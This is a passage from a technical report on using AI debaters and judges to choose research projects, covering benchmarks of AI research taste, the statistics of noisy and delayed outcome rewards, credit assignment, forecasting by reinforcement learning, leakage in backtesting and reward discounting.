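### Experimental taste

Researchers usually choose each experiment after learning from the last one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this, separately from their programming skill. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test described the experiments it wanted and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI programmer carried them out. At least two human experts from a pool of 24 attempted each task in the same way, and the model was compared with the best human attempt.

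The expert and the model each had 40 hours on one high-end GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

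So the best model now surpasses these experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, but it isn't especially good at predicting results. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61. Rerunning some experiments with new random seeds showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The latest models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

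Feedback helps explain how a mediocre forecaster can do well at the main task. A model that guesses wrong finds out within hours and tries something else. Jaffe and Sherburn partly removed this advantage on four tasks by withholding the scores and how they were calculated. The multiplier of one strong model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. A judge deciding on an 18-month project is even worse off, because it gets no results before its verdict.

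Moderately accurate predictions can save a lot of computing when results arrive quickly. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used a language model to choose which candidate solutions a research agent should run. The agent reached its usual 24-hour performance in roughly 15 hours. Its average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the language model could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

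### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Task | Sample | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Choose the better published method | 1,585 pairs | 51%, untrained | 77% |
| Wen and colleagues | The same, on difficult pairs | 45 pairs | 49%, expert majority | 64% |
| Mule and colleagues | Choose the better leaderboard entry | 869 pairs | 61%, GPT-5 | 77% |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models* | Rank changes within a setting | 598 experiments | 0.51, no records | 0.77 |
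| Bansal and colleagues | Predict the change in score | 269 ideas | 0, unrelated predictions | $R^2$ of 0.49 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Predict the next score | 1,173 experiments | Error of 0.61, last score | Error of about 0.4 |

Some of the differences come from the measures. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the predictions put a random pair in the right order with probability

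$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

By this rough conversion, Opus 5.5's $R^2$ of 0.49 corresponds to 75% of pairs ranked correctly. The rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.77 correspond to about 68% and 79%. For effectiveness in the execution study, the reviewers' scores correspond to 55% for AI ideas and 51% for human ones.

The tasks also differ. Wen and colleagues gave untrained models summaries of whole methods, while Bansal and colleagues gave their predictors the exact code, its current score and one small change. The predictors were also more than a year newer, and inconsistent answers were not marked wrong. These differences are enough to explain why untrained models looked useless in 2025 and fairly capable in late 2026, even if they have not learned to judge research in general.

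A judge can also assess proposals well and still forecast their results poorly. In the running example, most good proposals fail too, so only 17% of the projects that the judge endorses succeed, compared with 13% of those it rejects. Given one project that succeeded and one that failed, the judge's verdicts would favour the success only 54% of the time, with ties broken at random. The reviewers in the execution study did about as well. Their weak correlations could therefore reflect luck in the experiments as well as bad judgment, though luck alone wouldn't explain why the scores of AI ideas fell so much more than those of human ideas.

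### Predicting success and choosing what to run

All the studies in the table test predictions of whether a specified experiment will work, or how well. A laboratory also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and forecasting skill may not be enough for that.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers and had them propose 415 small follow-up experiments. Each model worked alone or as a team of copies, and usually proposed five experiments per paper. For each experiment, it stated what result would count as success and estimated the probability of that result. It also ranked the five experiments. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors rated the experiments' value.

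The models' forecasts beat a simple base rate, and their first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks. But Kanke found no evidence that those choices were better than the experiment the model had written first. Studying the code and searching the literature didn't measurably improve the forecasts, since a fresh copy of the model did about as well with only the paper and the five descriptions. This contrasts with the large benefit from experimental records, which contain measured results that a literature search may not find.

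Success also depended on the threshold the proposer chose. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis about prediction errors in a language model, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. The three that required a difference of at least five percentage points succeeded, while the fourth, which required eight, failed. Rewarding such outcomes would train debaters to set low thresholds, a version of the lenient-measure problem.

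Reviewers found informative evidence in half of the sound experiments that missed their own targets. A judge that predicted success perfectly would undervalue these informative failures.

### Is the direction worth years?

The value of a research direction depends even less on whether its first experiment works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project has a 60% chance of a small success worth 1 unit, and another has a 10% chance of opening a field worth 20 units. A judge asked which project is more likely to succeed should choose the first, although a laboratory that cares about value should prefer the second, because its expected value is 2 units rather than 0.6. To compare the projects' value, the judge has to estimate what later work each would make possible, and none of the forecasting tests measured how well judges do this.

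Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. Its results still give some reason for caution about new directions. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that contained a component new to the literature. Most submissions adjusted or combined known methods. That is often a good way to improve a score in 40 hours, but it doesn't help much in deciding which unfamiliar idea deserves several years of work.

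The closest evidence on research directions comes from what whole fields choose to study. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas through 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. Their human standard was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. On ideas, the proposals reached only 18% of that standard.

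The agents' proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach or the research plan. The agents might have found good ideas that people had missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review a selection of proposals without telling them who had written each one. The experts rated AI proposals with no human counterpart lowest. But these experts, like the first reviewers in the execution study, were judging what they expected to succeed.

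Agreement with a field is also a doubtful measure of a research direction's value, because the whole field can be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. Judges trained on later citations could learn the same kind of mistake if a field kept citing work in the wrong direction.

Researchers in the execution study had three months, and most of the other experiments took hours. For decisions on that scale, a judge who is right 70% of the time, as in the running example, is plausible when the experiment is well specified and the judge has records of similar ones. No comparable measurement supports that figure for choosing between research directions whose value takes years to establish.

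## How much can debaters learn from few, late and noisy outcomes?

If nobody knows how accurate a judge is about long-term research, a laboratory might prefer to wait for results. But when four out of five good projects fail, a debater can recommend the right project and still get no reward. A short calculation shows how many results it takes to average out this luck. The other evidence comes from reinforcement learning theory and from AI systems that learned to forecast public events.

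### One verdict against ten outcomes

Training favours good proposals only if they earn noticeably more than weak ones on average. Suppose the average rewards of the two kinds differ by $d$, and the reward has variance $\sigma^2$ within each kind. The number of examples needed to see the difference is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has variance $p(1-p)$. For the running example, this gives:

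| | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of good proposals | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average reward of weak proposals | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Squared difference | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average variance | 0.21 | 0.125 |
| Variance divided by squared difference | 1.3 | 12.5 |

One verdict therefore carries as much signal as nine or ten outcomes. To make the difference between good and weak proposals twice as large as its standard error, the laboratory needs verdicts on about 11 proposals of each kind, or results from 100 finished projects of each kind. Outcomes vary less than verdicts here, but good and weak proposals have such similar success rates that quality explains only 2% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 16% of the variation in verdicts.

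A less accurate judge loses this advantage. If the judge is right about both kinds of proposal with probability $a$, the variance is $a(1-a)$ and the difference is $2a-1$. A verdict and an outcome carry equal signal when

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{(2a-1)^2}=12.5$$

which happens at an accuracy of about 57%. Even at 52%, 12 or 13 verdicts on different proposals would match one outcome, and the laboratory could collect them in an afternoon.

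However, these figures account only for noise, and more data can't correct bias in the verdicts. Suppose the judge endorses 40% of good proposals and 60% of weak ones, perhaps because the good ones are more ambitious. The ratio is then $0.24/0.04=6$. Training on verdicts would teach the debater to prefer weak proposals, with about half as many examples as it would need to learn the opposite from outcomes, and more verdicts would only strengthen that mistaken preference.

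The comparison also depends on how often research succeeds. In short machine-learning experiments that adjust a known method, good projects might succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 30%. The ratio for outcomes would then be 2.5, and one verdict would be worth only about two outcomes. For breakthroughs, the rates might be 2% and 1%. The ratio would then be about 148, and one verdict would be worth more than 100 outcomes.

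Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives a similar rule for language models that work through long tasks. If a good decision leads to success only with probability $P$, because so much can go wrong afterwards, the number of attempts needed to measure its value grows as $1/P$. Li also calculates how many attempts a model needs to find an unusually good option. If a proposer writes an outstanding proposal once in 200 attempts, producing one takes about 200 debates with verdict rewards, but could take about 200 research projects with outcome rewards.

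### Many decisions behind one result

The calculation so far treats each proposal as one decision. In practice, one reward often trains a long series of decisions. If a model makes $T$ decisions before receiving a single reward $R$, the policy gradient estimate is

$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the decision made in situation $s_t$, and $b$ is the baseline. The same multiplier, $R-b$, applies to every decision, including those that did not affect the result. The terms for those irrelevant decisions average zero over many projects, but they add noise in any one project.

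*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that the variance of the whole estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions, $T$. This holds if the terms in the sum are uncorrelated, which makes the variance of the sum $T$ times that of one term, and if the reward depends only weakly on any single decision. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies the same argument to language models that carry out long tasks. With 50 decisions instead of one, a laboratory would need roughly 50 times as many results to see the effect of a particular decision equally clearly.

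$T$ counts only the decisions that the reward trains. If human researchers carry out the project, their choices affect the result but don't count towards $T$, because training doesn't adjust them. Learning is much harder if the same AI system argues for the project and then runs it, with one final reward for everything. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites software agents that take about 64 turns per task, and notes that one wrong step can cause dozens of correct steps to receive the same penalty. A laboratory can limit the problem by applying the outcome reward to the funding debate and training the system's research skills separately.

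Experiments show that longer tasks are harder to learn from one final reward. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained on simulated household tasks completed 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps, but 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of attempts made partial progress but got the same zero reward as attempts that made none. Longer tasks are also harder in themselves, so noise may explain only part of the decline.

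### What baselines and value functions recover

Subtracting a baseline is the simplest way to reduce the noise, but it does little when success is rare. In the running example, subtracting the average success rate of 15% lowers the average squared reward from 0.15 to 0.1275, a reduction of only 15%. For verdicts, where half of the rewards are 1, subtracting the average halves the average squared reward.

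A fixed baseline can be worse than no baseline during a long project. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Outcomes to Actions* that a badly chosen baseline adds noise in proportion to the square of its error. Suppose a pilot has failed and the project now has a 5% chance of success. A baseline still set at 15% is off by 10 percentage points, whereas using no baseline is equivalent to a baseline of zero, which is off by only five.

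A value function avoids this by updating its prediction as the project goes on. In the earlier example, the prediction rose from 15% to 30% after a good pilot and fell to 5% after a bad one. Suppose that 60% of good proposals and 20% of weak ones produce a good pilot. Their overall success rates are then

$$0.6\times0.30+0.4\times0.05=0.20$$
$$0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.05=0.10$$

as in the running example. If the laboratory uses the updated prediction as the reward, the average difference between good and weak proposals is still 0.10, but the variance falls from 0.125 to 0.0125. The ratio becomes 1.25 instead of 12.5. A pilot result would then carry about as much signal as a verdict.

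This tenfold saving comes from removing the effect of luck after the pilot, and it depends on the 30% and 5% predictions being right. Salimans and colleagues warn that value functions and discounting later rewards can both bias training. According to Li's analysis, predictions of unlikely successes must have a small relative error, so mistaking a 2% chance for 4% is as harmful as mistaking 20% for 40%.

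Learning a value function also takes time. Jiang and colleagues compared PPO, which learns one, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as a fixed baseline. GRPO became unstable in long tasks, while PPO stayed stable but learned slowly because its value function had to improve first.

### Assigning credit in hindsight

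*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) takes another approach, working backwards from the result. It compares the probability that a model chooses an action with the probability that it chose that action given the eventual result. If the two are equal, the action had no bearing on the result and gets no credit.

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ before the result, and $h(a\mid R)$ its probability once the result $R$ is known. The advantage of the action, meaning its average reward above the baseline, is

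$$A(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a\mid R)}\right)R\right]$$

In the running example, half of all proposals are good, but they produce two-thirds of the successes. A good proposal that succeeds therefore scores $1-0.5/0.667=+0.25$, and a weak one that succeeds scores $1-0.5/0.333=-0.5$. Any proposal that fails scores 0. On average, good proposals still score +0.05 and weak ones −0.05, as with an ordinary baseline, but the variance is almost 90% lower.

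To get this apparently large gain from the same results, the laboratory has to know that two-thirds of successes come from good proposals, which is much of what training was supposed to discover. Estimating this fraction from scratch takes about as many finished projects as the direct comparison, so the method is more useful if older projects have already supplied the estimate. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem.

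Jiang and colleagues try to make such estimates with less data by grouping actions that mean nearly the same thing, so that two differently worded requests for the same information count as evidence about the same action. A laboratory could similarly group proposals that use the same kind of method. This helps only if proposals stay in separate groups when they differ in details that determine whether a project works.

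A language model could also read the record of a finished project and judge which steps mattered. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a method by Tan and colleagues in which the model re-estimates the value of each step after the task ends. In research, such a model might be able to tell whether an experiment failed because a freezer broke or because the hypothesis was false. Training would then depend on a judge again, although this judge would have seen the result. Zhang warns that such assessments are only proxies for what caused the result until someone checks them by changing the step and observing what happens.

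### Rejected proposals have no results

Credit assignment doesn't help when a project was never carried out, because there is no result to learn from. Missing results are a particular problem for GRPO and similar methods, which compare several outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a model produces eight debates about one proposal, and the laboratory funds it. The project has only one result, so the proposer gets the same reward in all eight debates. Each reward equals the group's average, so the multiplier on every update is zero and the proposer learns nothing about which arguments were better. With verdict rewards, the judge can decide each debate separately, so the rewards can differ.

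Comparing different proposals avoids the zero multipliers, but the laboratory still sees results only for the ones it chose.

One remedy is to fund by lottery, with better odds for endorsed proposals, and then correct for the odds. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the laboratory funded proposal $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability with which it did so. The estimated average result if it had funded all $n$ proposals is

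$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i}{p_i}R_i$$

A project that had a 10% chance of funding counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar proposals that lost the lottery. As *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) explains, this weighting gives an unbiased estimate, but unequal weights reduce the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted results that would be as informative.

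Suppose the laboratory has 100 good proposals, of which the judge endorses 70. It funds 90% of the endorsed ones and 10% of the others, which makes 63 and 3 projects. Each endorsed project has a weight $w$ of about 1.1 and each rejected one a weight of 10. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{100^2}{378}\approx26$$

The 66 finished projects provide about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones. Most of the loss comes from the three rejected projects, which together represent 30 proposals.

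The laboratory could cap the weights. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to 47, but the rejected proposals then count half as much as they should. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes this trade-off, in which a lower cap reduces variance but increases bias.

Funding more rejected projects by lottery would reduce the problem, and it may sacrifice fewer successes than expected. In the running example, endorsed projects succeed 17% of the time and rejected ones 13%, so replacing an endorsed project with a rejected one lowers the chance of success by four percentage points. But the lottery has to give every kind of proposal some chance. If the laboratory never funds proposals above a certain budget, no weighting of the observed outcomes can show how those proposals would have done.

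### Good teams can make bad decisions look right

A project's result also depends on who carries it out and with how much money. If the laboratory assigns teams at random, this adds no noise beyond what the calculation already includes, because the 20% and 10% success rates are averages over strong and weak teams. The laboratory could reduce the noise slightly by recording which team ran each project and comparing projects that had similar teams.

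Outcomes are a much worse training signal if the debate affects how resources are allocated. Suppose the laboratory gives its best team to the proposals that sounded most promising, and that this team raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. A weak proposal with a persuasive advocate then succeeds 25% of the time, while a good proposal with a poor advocate and an ordinary team succeeds 20% of the time. The main reason for using outcomes was that arguments can't change them, but in this case the outcome reward trains debaters to be persuasive, and collecting more results wouldn't help.

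Zhang states the general condition for learning from such records, which is that after accounting for everything recorded, the choice of option must be unrelated to how well each option would have turned out. Zhang also proves that when the record omits something important, it may be impossible to tell even whether a decision helped or did harm. For example, a laboratory might fund ambitious projects only when its best engineer is free, and cautious ones otherwise. If every project succeeds and nobody recorded the engineer's availability, nobody could tell from the results whether ambitious projects are a good idea in general.

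Random assignment, which Si, Hashimoto and Yang used in their execution study, avoids this. A laboratory could assign some of its projects randomly, but an important project would sometimes go to the wrong team.

### Results that arrive for an old model

After 18 months, the debater that argued for a project may have changed. Training can correct for this by multiplying the old reward by a ratio, the new model's probability of writing the text divided by the old model's. For long texts this ratio becomes extreme. If the new model is 1% less likely to write each of 500 tokens, the ratio is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, and the old debate has almost no effect on the update. If it is 1% more likely to write each token, the ratio is about 145, and one lucky project could dominate the update.

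GRPO limits these ratios token by token. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used a common limit of 20%. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction the reward favours, that token no longer affects the update. This prevents extreme updates but also discards part of what the model could have learned from the late result.

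An 18-month backlog would contain debates from many versions of the model, and pooling them with equal weight can be worse than discarding the oldest. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) analyses this problem for records from several older systems. Suppose a laboratory has equally many results from a recent version and an old one, and the old results have ten times the variance after correction. If the estimate from the recent results alone has a variance of 1, pooling everything equally raises it to 2.75, because the noisy results count as much as the others. Giving each old result a tenth of the weight of a recent one lowers the variance to 0.91, only 9% less than using the recent results alone.

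The result itself doesn't become stale, because a method that failed to replicate did so whichever model recommended it. A laboratory can therefore show the old proposal to its current model and score the model's response against the known result. Most successful training on delayed outcomes works like this, though so far it has taught models to forecast events rather than debate research.

### Forecasters that learned from real events

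Forecasting resembles research funding in that a good judgment can turn out badly. The usual reward is the negative *Brier score*, where the score is the squared difference between the predicted probability $\hat p$ and the result $y$:

$$(\hat p-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true belief, but luck still affects each score. If a project has a 20% chance of success, a forecast of 20% scores better than one of 30% when the project fails, but worse when it succeeds.

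*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested how much this luck slows learning by training a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the correct answer. In another, the correct answer was treated as a probability and replaced with the result of a weighted coin flip, so 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. A third version rewarded only the format of the model's answer.

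After 512 problems, the model trained on exact answers was right about 75% of the time. The model trained on noisy outcomes (coin flips) was right about 65% of the time, no better than the 67.5% of the model that learned only the format and had no information about the answers. When Levy trained models on the results of real forecasting questions, they ended up predicting 50% for everything. He had more success rewarding models for matching prediction-market prices, which combine many people's judgments and are less noisy than single results. For research, that would mean rewarding agreement with a group of forecasters, which is closer to a verdict than to an outcome.

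Levy added in October 2026 that a feature of his training method, GRPO, had probably weakened the outcome-based results. GRPO normally divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success, and the model produces forecasts of 0% and 20%. If the project fails, the 0% forecast scores better by 0.04. If it succeeds, the 20% forecast scores better by 0.36. The 20% forecast scores better on average, because $0.2\times0.36$ is more than $0.8\times0.04$. Dividing by the spread makes both gaps the same size, so the 0% forecast is rewarded more on average because failure is more common, and a research forecaster would learn to predict that such projects always fail.

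Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in 2025. With the division and without safeguards, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones. Their best version, which combined seven forecasts for each question, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151.

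A later experiment, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer questions. It trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events days to weeks away, sampling four forecasts for each event and scoring them all against the same result. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, better than the 0.211 of a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

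Those experiments used past events. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models trained on questions about events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening, the system asked 500 questions about the next day and stored the models' searches, reasoning and forecasts. The following evening, it looked up the answers, calculated the rewards and updated the models. After eight days, all three forecast better than before. But the system discarded an average of 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their answers in time. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

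One outcome can also be used to train a model on several forecasts. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast each of 1,028 past events as of several dates, using only news available by each date, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than the others partly because many questions had more than two possible answers, and the formula adds up the error on each.

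Training on only one date per event gave 0.668 on the first set, so the additional dates helped. They helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 when the result was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. For research, this suggests asking for a forecast when a project starts, after its pilot and halfway through. All three forecasts would be scored against the same result, though, so a lucky success would affect all of them.

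| Training | Real results used | Delay | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000, plus 100,000 generated questions | None, past events | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | None, past events | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Han and colleagues | Up to 500 a day for eight days | One day | Not comparable | Improved |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | None, past events | 0.731 | 0.626 |

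These experiments show that models can learn from noisy results if they have a thousand or more. A laboratory that finishes 100 projects a year would need ten years to match the smallest training set whose size is known. Forecasts are also easier to learn from than research decisions, because every question gets an answer whatever the model predicts, the forecast doesn't affect the event, and the same result gives each forecast in a group a different score.

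### Replaying old decisions

Training on past events removes the wait for outcomes. The developer chooses an earlier date, hides everything published since, asks the model for a forecast and scores it immediately. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The current model always makes the forecasts, so they aren't stale either.

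A laboratory could replay old proposals in the same way, but it would have to change what the debaters do. If the proposer always argues for an old proposal and is rewarded when the project succeeded, its arguments can't affect its reward, because the result is already fixed. The debaters have to give an answer that can be scored against the result, such as a probability of success. They could also choose between two proposals that the laboratory carried out and be rewarded according to the chosen project's result. Because both results are known, the reward can depend on which proposal they choose.

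Replay can't supply results for proposals that the laboratory rejected, and old results reflect the teams and budgets of the time. If a laboratory always gave its best people to one kind of project, the debaters would mistake the effect of better staff for the merit of the research. Choosing old projects from published papers would also leave out many failures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem with forecasting questions written from news reports, which cover things that happened far more often than things that didn't.

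### How the answer leaks in

The main danger of replay is that the model may already know what happened, because language models are trained on much of the internet. *TEMPO* (2026) notes that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. Training would then reward the debater for remembering results, and the debater could do very well on old proposals without learning anything about how to choose new ones.

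A model can have information about a project's outcome without having read about that project. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that anything written after the decision can carry information about its result. Suppose a laboratory tried an unfamiliar training method in 2023 and never published what it found. If the method became standard in 2025, a model trained on later papers could predict the experiment's result fairly well. Keeping the laboratory's records private therefore prevents only the most direct leaks.

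Even a vague memory can do a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from its honest value to the truth. The remaining error is $1-w$ times as large, so the squared error falls by a fraction

$$1-(1-w)^2$$

Suppose a model that doesn't know a project's outcome gives it a 20% chance of success, and the project succeeds. The squared error is 0.64. If partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls to 0.16. This reduction is 75% of the one perfect memory would produce. The effect is largest for surprising results that later writing covered thoroughly. These include unexpected breakthroughs, which a laboratory would most like its debaters to learn from.

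Leaks can also enter through the training procedure and the search tools. Turtel and colleagues showed their 2025 model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search restricted to earlier dates that still returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, a subject relevant to the search only because of the events of 6 January 2021. A search for old papers could similarly rank a neglected method highly because the method later became famous.

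Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data is an unreliable test for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after their training data ended, so the answers could not have leaked. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because models have more information about the period just before their training data ends, and that information goes out of date. Better evidence comes from a sudden change in accuracy at the exact end of the training data, or from comparison with a similar model whose data ended earlier. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the simple before-and-after test.

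Developers can also try to stop a model from using what it learned in training about later events. *TEMPO* describes reinforcement learning that trains a model to use only evidence from before a given date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims and keeping only those that a program has verified as early enough. For research proposals, it would be hard to catch every leak this way, since a debater's reasonable doubt about a method could come from training data that reported the method's failure.

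The safest choice is to use only results that appeared after the model's training data ended, as Ye and colleagues did, but this makes results scarce again. If the training data ended a year ago, a laboratory that finishes 100 projects a year has 100 usable results. In the running example, it would need 200 just to tell good proposals from weak ones. It also has to start collecting results again whenever it adopts a model with newer training data.

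## What discounting does to slow research directions

Reinforcement learning commonly makes later rewards count for less by setting the discount factor $\gamma$, which appears in MONA's objective and Sutton's value function, below 1. A developer might do this because a result today is worth more than the same result in five years, or might not care about the delay but hope that ignoring distant, noisy rewards will make training more stable. In a debate about research directions, a factor chosen for stability can decide which direction wins. Nobody has tested discounting on research decisions, so the evidence for this comes from theory, simulations and AI agents doing short tasks.

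### The effective horizon

The *discounted return* from time $t$ is

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later. The weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the *effective horizon*. With monthly steps, a factor of 0.97 gives a horizon of 33 months and 0.99 gives 100 months. Rewards don't vanish at the horizon, where they still count for about 37% of their value. The length of a step matters a lot, because 0.97 per day gives a horizon of only 33 days.

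*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) distinguishes two discount factors that are easy to confuse. The evaluation factor is part of the goal and sets how much a delay reduces a reward's value. The planning factor is a setting of the algorithm, and a developer can lower it if that leads to better decisions as measured by the evaluation factor.

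### A fast direction and a slow one

In another example with invented numbers, a laboratory has to choose between two research directions. Direction X has a 0.3 probability of yielding a reward of 1 after 6 months, and direction Y has a 0.2 probability of yielding a reward of 4 after 60 months.

| Monthly factor | Effective horizon | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.80 |
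| 0.99 | 100 months | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.982 | 56 months | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.97 | 33 months | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The ranking flips where $0.3\gamma^6=0.8\gamma^{60}$, which gives $\gamma=0.375^{1/54}\approx0.982$. At that factor, a result loses about 20% of its value for each year of delay. A laboratory that discounts by 5% a year should still choose Y, because its discounted value is 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the alternative.

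A discount rate of 20% a year can be reasonable in a fast-moving field. If there is a 2% chance each month that another group answers the question or that it stops mattering, the right monthly discount factor is 0.98, and X is slightly ahead. But that factor is an assumption about the field, and the laboratory should choose it deliberately. A developer who picks 0.97 because it worked in another project unintentionally assumes that the monthly chance is 3%.

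The example also assumes that both directions use the same resources. If Y occupied a whole team for 60 months, and the team could otherwise complete ten projects like X, those ten projects would be worth 3.0 in total, and X would be the better choice even without discounting. The laboratory can account for this by counting the staff time each project uses against its value, which is more accurate than discounting a project that mostly involves waiting.

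### When ignoring distant rewards helps

Discounting can make training more stable when many rewards follow each decision. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) used it to train simulated robots to walk. The paper aimed to maximize the undiscounted total reward and discounted only to reduce variance. Discounting also drops any effect of an action that appears long after the effective horizon. If the action has no such effects, the dropped rewards are only noise.

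For example, suppose a laboratory gets a reward every month for 60 months, each with independent noise of variance 1. An early decision adds 1 to each of the first three rewards and doesn't affect the rest. Without discounting, the total effect is 3 and the variance is 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effect falls to 2.71, but the variance falls to 5.3. The variance divided by the squared effect drops from 6.7 to 0.7, so the laboratory needs about a ninth as many examples.

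If the decision instead adds 1 only to the last reward, the same discount raises the ratio from 60 to more than a million, because it removes nearly all of the effect but keeps the noise from the early months.

Training with frequent rewards still makes this trade. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to decide where to divide text into tokens. The model receives many rewards along each text, and a discount factor of 0.99 stops distant parts of the text from adding noise to each other's training signal.

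A shorter horizon can also help when an agent plans with an inaccurate model of the world. In the setting that Jiang and colleagues studied in 2015, an agent estimates from limited data where each action leads, and then plans as if those estimates were correct. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

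Here $\gamma_e$ is the evaluation factor, $\gamma$ the planning factor, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $n$ the number of observations of each action in each state. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at that planning factor.

The left-hand term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when the two factors are equal. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with the planning factor because errors build up over more steps and because more policies could be optimal, so one of them is more likely to look good by chance. In a problem with ten states and two actions, there is usually one possible optimal policy at $\gamma=0$ and at least 256 when $\gamma$ is close to 1. More data shrinks this term, so the best planning factor rises.

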